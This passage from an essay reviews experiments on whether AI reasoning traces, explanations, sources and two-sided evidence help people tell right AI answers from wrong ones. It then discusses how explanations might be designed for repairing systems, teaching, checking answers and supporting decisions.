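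In Palod and colleagues' table, people who read the trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Half of the answers were wrong, so accepting more of them at random would have left accuracy at 50%. The extra correct judgements suggest that readers of the trace were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They were also as accurate as the group that saw arguments on both sides, which Palod and colleagues describe in their abstract as the only group to show a genuine improvement. The results for the trace don't support the abstract's claim that traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative" because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right.

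The last row of the table shows what the paper calls "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the group that saw no explanation, although Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and justifications significantly increased it. The measure is awkward because it falls when people accept more right answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones.

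People who read the two-sided arguments accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, but more of the answers they accepted were right. So the objections didn't simply make readers more suspicious. It isn't clear how they helped. In the one published example, where R1's answer is correct, the case against it is a list of slips someone might make in the calculation, such as getting a sign wrong.

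The statistical evidence is thin. The researchers compared each of the other groups with the two-sided group. The answer-alone group was significantly less accurate (*p* = 0.032), and readers of the one-sided argument accepted significantly more wrong answers (*p* = 0.017). The other ten comparisons of people's judgements were not significant, and neither significant result would remain so after a standard correction for running twelve tests. The researchers did not test the full trace against the answer alone. Because the trace and two-sided groups were almost equally accurate, that test would probably have given a similarly borderline result.

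Participants also said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the model reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the full trace. The trace was the only text that R1 had produced on the way to its answer, while the argument came from a model that was given only the answer. Readers apparently judged how well an explanation described R1's reasoning by how clear or convincing it was.

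Readers rarely rejected an answer when they found its trace helpful. They accepted about 84% of wrong answers when they found the trace helpful and 22% when they didn't, based on a calculation from the published rates. They may have suspected a mistake because the trace was unconvincing. They may also have called the trace unhelpful because they had already decided against the answer.

### Finding a planted error

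Other researchers plant mistakes in a trace and ask people to find them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, a short text, an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, but in the rest the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

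People said yes for 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the missing steps. They also said yes for 15.5% of the sound chains, so some of that 39% may have been false alarms. Readers can find a contradiction from the text alone, but they can notice a missing step only if they know it belongs there. For example, a trace could conclude that the man with the sore toe has gout without ever mentioning infection, and every sentence in it might still be true.

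Some of the missing steps may not have looked like mistakes, because people routinely leave out what seems obvious. But omissions were the most common fault Park and colleagues found in unaltered reasoning from six AI models. When the models checked reasoning, they had the same difficulty as people in spotting missing steps. Prompting them to look specifically for missing steps raised detection to 90%, but also led them to flag half of the sound chains.

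Park and colleagues conclude that people trust reasoning when they agree with the verdict, even if the reasoning is flawed. Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82), but trust was also lower among people who noticed an error. On a seven-point scale, it averaged 1.99 among those who spotted an error and 3.12 among those who missed one, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. The study can't show whether noticing an error lowered trust or whether people who disliked the verdict looked harder for errors.

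The researchers also varied the tone of the chains. People reported an error in 50.4% of chains with hedges such as "might", 47.0% of those with neutral wording and 40.5% of those with phrases such as "without doubt". Confident wording barely changed how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the effect on error reporting. These averages appear to include chains without errors, so some of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. According to the paper, the effect was greatest for missing steps, which people already found hardest to notice.

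### Plans, subproblems and plain steps

The layout of a trace may also affect how easily people find an error. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and kept only the problems it got right in all six. They then planted one error in some of the traces. Fifty people looked for errors and chose the format they liked best overall.

| Format | Favourite of | Planted errors located | False alarms on sound traces |
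|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Majority choice from several chains | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred plans and subproblems but were better at checking plain text. The preference is slight, since 13 people chose plans and 11 each chose subproblems and plain text. The gap between plans and plain text in locating errors is much larger and unlikely to be due to chance. People located errors almost as well in subproblems as in plain text, but more often saw errors that weren't there. Each percentage for errors and false alarms is based on roughly 25 judgements, so the gap in false alarms is about five people versus two. The paper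 reports no significance tests for its main results.

A plan may make errors harder to locate because the reader has to check both the plan and whether the solution follows it. The experiment can't confirm this, because the formats also differed in length and wording.

People were only partly right about which format helps them check. Sixteen of the 50 thought subproblems best supported critical evaluation, although that format produced the most false alarms. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, the largest group, also 16 people, correctly chose plain text.

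Locating 95.5% of errors is far better than any result in the experiment with exam problems, but the task was also much easier. The traces averaged fewer than four steps, and the problem usually contained the information readers needed to check each step. The study is therefore useful for comparing formats but a poor guide to how many errors people would find in a long trace on an unfamiliar subject.

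### Sources and contradictions

Readers who can't check an argument themselves may still be able to check it against something else, such as a source. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

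| | Answer alone | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct final answers | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

When people saw only the model's answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

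Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, which is the result other papers usually cite, but the increase was 11 points for right answers and less than 5 for wrong ones. The one-sided argument in the exam experiment had a similar effect, raising acceptance by about 14 and 4 points. In Kim and colleagues' study, the increase for wrong answers may have been smaller partly because people were already accepting most of them, which left less room for an increase. If we take the study's figures at face value and half of the answers are wrong, the explanations do more good than harm unless accepting a wrong answer is more than 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

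Sources moved the two rates in opposite directions, as a useful explanation should. Yet people opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could have, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which a chatbot's sources often aren't.

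Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions seem to have helped people catch mistakes, but only three questions had them, and those questions may have differed in other ways.

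### Knowing something the AI doesn't

Sometimes the reader has information that the AI lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to decide whether to hire each of 40 invented candidates. Participants made each decision alone, then saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro and could change their minds. For the first 20 candidates, people and the AI had ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, people also had a rating for personality, which counted most towards the correct decision. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.

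Some participants saw only a message that the AI was thinking, while others watched a short or long version of its reasoning appear. Once they had the extra rating, people agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without its reasoning, 81.3% with the short version and 81.7% with the long one. The extra rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one.

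These differences are statistically significant, but "crowds out" is a strong description of them. People who saw the reasoning still got more than four-fifths of the benefit. Reasoning had also made decisions slightly more accurate for the first 20 candidates, so part of the smaller gain comes from a higher starting point. It is still striking that participants deferred to the AI more when they could read its reasoning, even though they had already made their own decision and knew exactly what that reasoning was missing.

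### Longer explanations, more confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how confident people were in a model's answers instead of whether they accepted them. In their experiments, 301 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Few of them had special knowledge of the topics.

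The researchers calculated how often a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People scored 59% or 60% with the models' ordinary explanations. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored between 75% and 78%, so these probabilities contained useful information about the answers' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

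In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Some answers came with only a statement of confidence, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", and others with a paragraph, typically 64 to 115 words long. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at picking out the right ones, scoring 54% with the paragraph and 57% with the bare statement. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found no difference in agreement between short and long reasoning, perhaps because even their short version was a complete argument.

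People did respond sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases where such wording matched the model's confidence, people were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. This didn't make their own answers to multiple-choice questions more accurate. With four options, rejecting a wrong one still leaves three to choose from. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people who changed the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Recognising a likely mistake helps only if the person can then find the right answer or ask someone who can.

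### Why the results differ

Whether readers could check the answer themselves probably matters most. Lim and colleagues cite Fok and Weld for the view that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. Their own results fit this, since readers of short arithmetic and logic traces could redo the steps. The exam experiment fits less well. Among people who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the full trace. Among those who said they already knew the answer, it was 80.0% with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. The second comparison is unreliable because it rests on few judgements (about 35 in the answer-alone group, judging by the averages). But the first suggests that a trace can help people who can't solve the problem. They may have followed one step and seen that it was wrong, or noticed hesitation in R1's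 trace, but nobody has tested which.

The proportion of wrong answers also varies and affects which format looks best. Suppose R1 had been right 90% of the time instead of half the time, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Readers of the full trace would have judged 72% of answers correctly and readers of the two-sided arguments 66%, although the two groups did equally well in the actual experiment. These figures are only illustrative, because people would probably accept more answers from a model that was usually right. But they show why an experiment in which half the answers are wrong can't determine the best format for a more reliable model.

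Some studies report only an overall result, which doesn't show how people did when the model was wrong. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers were 29% more accurate on 12 questions when they had a language model's explanations, which the paper takes as evidence that step-by-step reasoning improves decisions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports results for right and wrong advice separately. The AI in its experiment was right 75% of the time. People followed 67.8% of its right advice with one display and 77.4% with a richer one, but with the richer display they also followed more of its wrong advice, about 65% instead of 56%. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, cite similar evidence that highlighting parts of a chain of thought can help people recognise right answers but make wrong ones more persuasive.

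The studies also differ in whether participants got feedback. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people learned the right answer after each question and adjusted how much they relied on the model within a few rounds. They seemed to learn from the results rather than from differences between its good and bad arguments. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues gave feedback, so their participants had to judge from the text, as chatbot users often do.

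Finally, taking part in a study may make people more careful. Park and colleagues, like Lim and colleagues, asked participants whether a trace contained an error, which few people ask themselves when reading a chatbot's reply. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT, and these people opened its sources 64% of the time. In the main experiment, which was online with nobody watching, participants opened them 26% of the time.

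## How should explanations be designed, given this evidence?

An explanation that helps an engineer find a fault may be useless to a doctor with a patient waiting. Designers need to know what the user is trying to do before they decide whether an explanation should follow the machine's steps, an expert's way of explaining, or neither. The table shows how much this choice can vary for the man with the sore toe, assuming he also has a fever and a cut on his foot.

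| The user wants to | The explanation should follow | For the man with the sore toe |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the system | The machine's own steps | The program diagnosed gout without using his temperature |
| Learn the subject | Usually an expert's way of explaining | Thiazides make the kidneys retain uric acid, which forms crystals in joints |
| Check an answer | Neither: it should point to whatever is quickest to verify | The laboratory found crystals and no bacteria in the joint fluid |
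| Make a decision | Neither: it should start from the user's own hypotheses | His pill and the wedding support gout, but the fever and the cut support infection |

### Repairing the system

Someone repairing a system needs a faithful explanation, even if it is hard to read. Clancey found gaps in MYCIN's rules by reading the rules themselves, and a reconstructed explanation might have hidden those gaps. *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of a program that detects lung cancer and bases a diagnosis on a mark outside the lung. An engineer needs to see that the program relied on that mark, and could miss the fault if the program explained the diagnosis as a radiologist would.

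A language model's chain of thought isn't a good enough record for this purpose, because it may leave out whatever determined the answer. It is safer to change the input and see whether the answer changes. Conklin and North propose a workspace in which users could remove a source or passage from a conversation, repeat the task several times and compare the results.

Conklin and North also warn that deleting a step on the screen doesn't change a computation that has already happened. The edit has an effect only if it is included in a new request, and even then the deleted claim may still appear in a later answer or summary. Their design would therefore show users exactly what the next request retains. So far, the prototype only lets people view and navigate the reasoning, and Conklin and North have not reported how well people work with it.

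### Learning from the system

Students usually need the kind of explanation an expert would give them, with extra teaching of the kind the radiologists gave. The explanation doesn't have to describe the program's computation, as long as the medical content is correct.

An explanation should change when it doesn't work. *Explanations as Dialogues* describes a hypothetical student who gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times and receives the same correct explanation each time. She makes the mistake because she misreads which term to isolate, and a human tutor would probably notice this.

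Leaving out the AI's recommendation may also help people learn. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, cites an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people who saw an AI's explanation without its recommendation made better decisions and learned more. They may have learned more because they had to draw the conclusion themselves.

Imitating experts is a poor goal, however, when the machine has learned something they haven't. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues describe trying to teach people some of what it had learned. They searched the program's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to ideas behind its moves, and kept only the ideas that a weaker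 version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that seemed new compared with human games.

Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these ideas, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and tried new puzzles on the same ideas. All four did better on the new puzzles. With so few players and no comparison group, some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier puzzles. But the study shows why explanations that match expert reasoning aren't always desirable. If AlphaZero had explained its moves the way grandmasters do, the players would mostly have heard what they already knew.

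The researchers selected ideas from the machine that another player could learn, rather than simply handing over its calculations. They taught these ideas in a way that suited people, using examples much as a coach might.

Chess players can also be confident that AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas are worth learning, because it wins. In medicine, an unfamiliar pattern could be a discovery or a mistake like the mark outside the lung. A hospital would need evidence from patients' outcomes before teaching the pattern.

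### Checking an answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person decide whether to accept a single answer only as far as it lets them verify that answer. They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant for this decision, because a reader can check an answer against a sound argument even if the argument doesn't describe how the answer was found.

Fok and Weld support this with a list of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The combination did better than either alone in only three of the other 24, and there was no clear sign that the explanations were responsible. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results.

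Checking the AI's answer also has to be worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh, though not always consciously, the effort and benefits of doing the task themselves, checking the AI's answer or accepting it unchecked.

Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five, and a person loses ten minutes by accepting a wrong answer. Accepting every answer then wastes an average of two minutes per answer, so a check is worthwhile only if it takes less than that. An explanation that shortens the check from eight minutes to four shouldn't change what the person does, but one that shortens it to one minute should. If the AI improves until it is wrong only one time in 50, even a perfect check saves an average of only 12 seconds per answer.

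Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right about 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. The main results fit the account:

- Highlighted paths reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 squares by 50) but not clearly in the smaller ones, which people could solve more easily themselves.
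- Written directions such as "left, up, right" led to more overreliance than highlights, and about as much as no explanation.
- People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.
- In an experiment that measured how much people valued explanations, they put a higher value on those that were easier to use and on those for harder mazes.

In one version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. This result rests on only about 45 wrong answers. The design is also a strange one to copy, because a program that can colour the illegal part of its path has detected its own mistake and could withhold the answer.

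Maze solutions are unusually easy to check because anyone can recognise a wall. A wrong diagnosis may contain no error that obvious, as many of DeepRare's failures showed.

Fok and Weld describe a variation closer to diagnosis, in which the task is to find the nearest of three exits. A path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are further away, so Fok and Weld expect an explanation to help only if it gives the shortest path to each exit. By the same reasoning, a doctor can't check a diagnosis of gout from the evidence for gout alone. The explanation also has to show how well the evidence fits an infected joint.

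### A trace rewritten for its readers

Developers can try to make a language model's reasoning trace easier to check. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) prompted models to write self-contained steps and label each part, for example as a goal, premise or partial result. Readers could click on a step to highlight the earlier steps it depended on, or correct a step and have the model continue from there.

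In an online experiment, each participant saw four math word problems with answers from Llama 3.3-70B, two right and two wrong. They judged whether each answer was correct and, if they thought it wasn't, wrote feedback so that the model could try again. The analysis covers 80 people, after excluding those who failed attention checks or who repeatedly copied text, which suggested they were using outside tools.

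| | Labelled steps | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who caught at least one wrong answer | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
| Average success in correcting wrong answers, among those people | 36% | 60% |

People found the labelled steps significantly easier to use and more useful, but they were no better at finding or correcting errors. All three measures of performance were lower with the labelled steps, though Schröppel found no significant difference in judgement or correction. The difference in how many people caught at least one wrong answer was closer to significance, with a simple test giving a *p*-value of about 0.06.

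The labelled version was about three times as long, partly because each step had to repeat information that ordinary text leaves implicit. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefits. This would fit the account based on checking effort, since each step could be easier to check while the whole trace still took longer. Another possible explanation is that the errors differed, because the model wrote separate solutions for each group.

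If length was the problem, designers should keep the labels and links but show much less text at once. The passages most worth showing are those a reader can compare with something outside the argument, such as a laboratory result or the relevant sentence in a source.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some answers can't be checked before a decision has to be made. Nobody can verify today that a borrower will repay a loan next year, however clearly an AI explains its prediction. In such cases, a designer can at least try to get people to think about the decision themselves.

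Cognitive forcing makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. People may have to give their own answer before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos report in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such designs reduced overreliance significantly compared with showing explanations alone. However, participants tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit was also greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the least help.

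People who have to think harder may reject good advice as well as bad. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that cognitive forcing also made participants in that study accept fewer right answers. A hospital could therefore reserve the extra step for decisions where accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm, which would also annoy staff less often.

Whether people decide before or after seeing an explanation seems to matter. In experiments described in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, people tended to defer more to the AI if they saw an explanation before making their own diagnosis. But deciding first isn't enough by itself to prevent overreliance, which was still high in the loan study even though everyone decided first.

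### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes a more radical change. He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. Miller thinks AI systems should be more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

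If a doctor suggests gout for the man with the sore toe, the system would list his pill and the wedding as evidence for it, and the fever and the cut as evidence against it. The doctor could then ask about infection and get the same kind of list. The system might also narrow down the options, but it wouldn't necessarily identify the right one. The argument for two-sided explanations is similar, but in that case the AI has already given an answer.

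The proposal draws on Klein's later work on how experts make sense of a situation. Experts use intuition to reach a few likely explanations, then look for evidence for and against each one. The system has to supply that evidence, but it doesn't have to reason like an expert. Miller recommends this approach for medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider.

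When he described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. That is weak evidence of what people would choose after using both, especially since participants in earlier experiments disliked designs that made them work harder.

In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), Le and colleagues compared the approaches. In their main experiment, 302 people judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. One group saw a model's prediction with an explanation, and another saw evidence for and against each price band but no prediction.

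| | Prediction with explanation | Evidence for and against each price |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82% | 76% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 53% |

People who saw only the evidence were better at separating the model's right predictions from its wrong ones, and they took no longer. Because they couldn't see the prediction, the figures measure how often the evidence led them to the same answer, not whether they accepted advice. Misleading evidence could still lead everyone to the wrong answer. In one case, it pointed strongly to a medium price for a house in the high band, and all the participants chose medium.

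The model was also wrong about half of the houses, which favours a design that weakens its influence. If people behaved the same way with a better model, those who saw its predictions would give more correct answers than those who did not once it was right more than about 76% of the time. This holds even if everyone who disagreed with a wrong prediction chose the right price.

A third group saw an explanation of the prediction without learning which price it supported. They agreed with the model almost as often when it was wrong (54%) as when it was right (59%). Gajos and Mamykina had found that leaving out the answer helped, but Le and colleagues point out that the link between explanation and answer was easier to see in Gajos and Mamykina's study. Leaving out the answer can only work if people can tell which answer the explanation supports.

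Kornowicz (2025) found that Miller's approach didn't significantly improve people's estimates. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the chance that each person earned more than the median income. The group testing the approach had to click to see the evidence for and against. Four estimates per participant may have been too few to detect a small benefit. But participants also made little use of the evidence, and the approach depends on people wanting to examine it.

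The newest test, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some got a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, some could explore evidence without a recommendation, and some had no help. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, and those who saw only a recommendation took 28.9.

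Benk and Miller were more interested in how much evidence people required before they said yes. They measured this threshold from the hit rate *H* (how often people accepted a theme that was present) and the false alarm rate *F* (how often they accepted one that wasn't):

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*Z* converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher *c* means that people demand more evidence. The baseline *c* was 1.16. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation lowered it by only 0.09, which wasn't significant.

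Suppose people are moderately good at telling real themes from false ones, with *Z*(*H*) exceeding *Z*(*F*) by 1. At the baseline, they would accept about 25% of real themes and 5% of false ones. With a recommendation and explanation, they would accept about 37% and 9%. This lower threshold, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", could be an improvement, because people without help were very reluctant to say yes. It would be harmful in a task such as identifying criminal suspects, where a false alarm may do much more damage than a miss.

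They also write that experts are just as susceptible as novices. The participants were members of the public with varying levels of relevant knowledge. More knowledge made them better at telling real themes from false ones but had no significant effect on their threshold. That is a reason to test professionals, whose thresholds may come from years of training and from responsibility for the result.

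Only a handful of systems have put evaluative AI into practice, according to Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*. They propose storing evidence and hypotheses as a network of supporting and opposing arguments, each with a weight that users can challenge. The program would then rank the hypotheses by their calculated strength. In their medical example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, while a drug that opens the airways scores 0.31. The tie leaves the doctor to choose between the top two, but a ranking with one clear leader could work much like the recommendation that Miller wanted to avoid.
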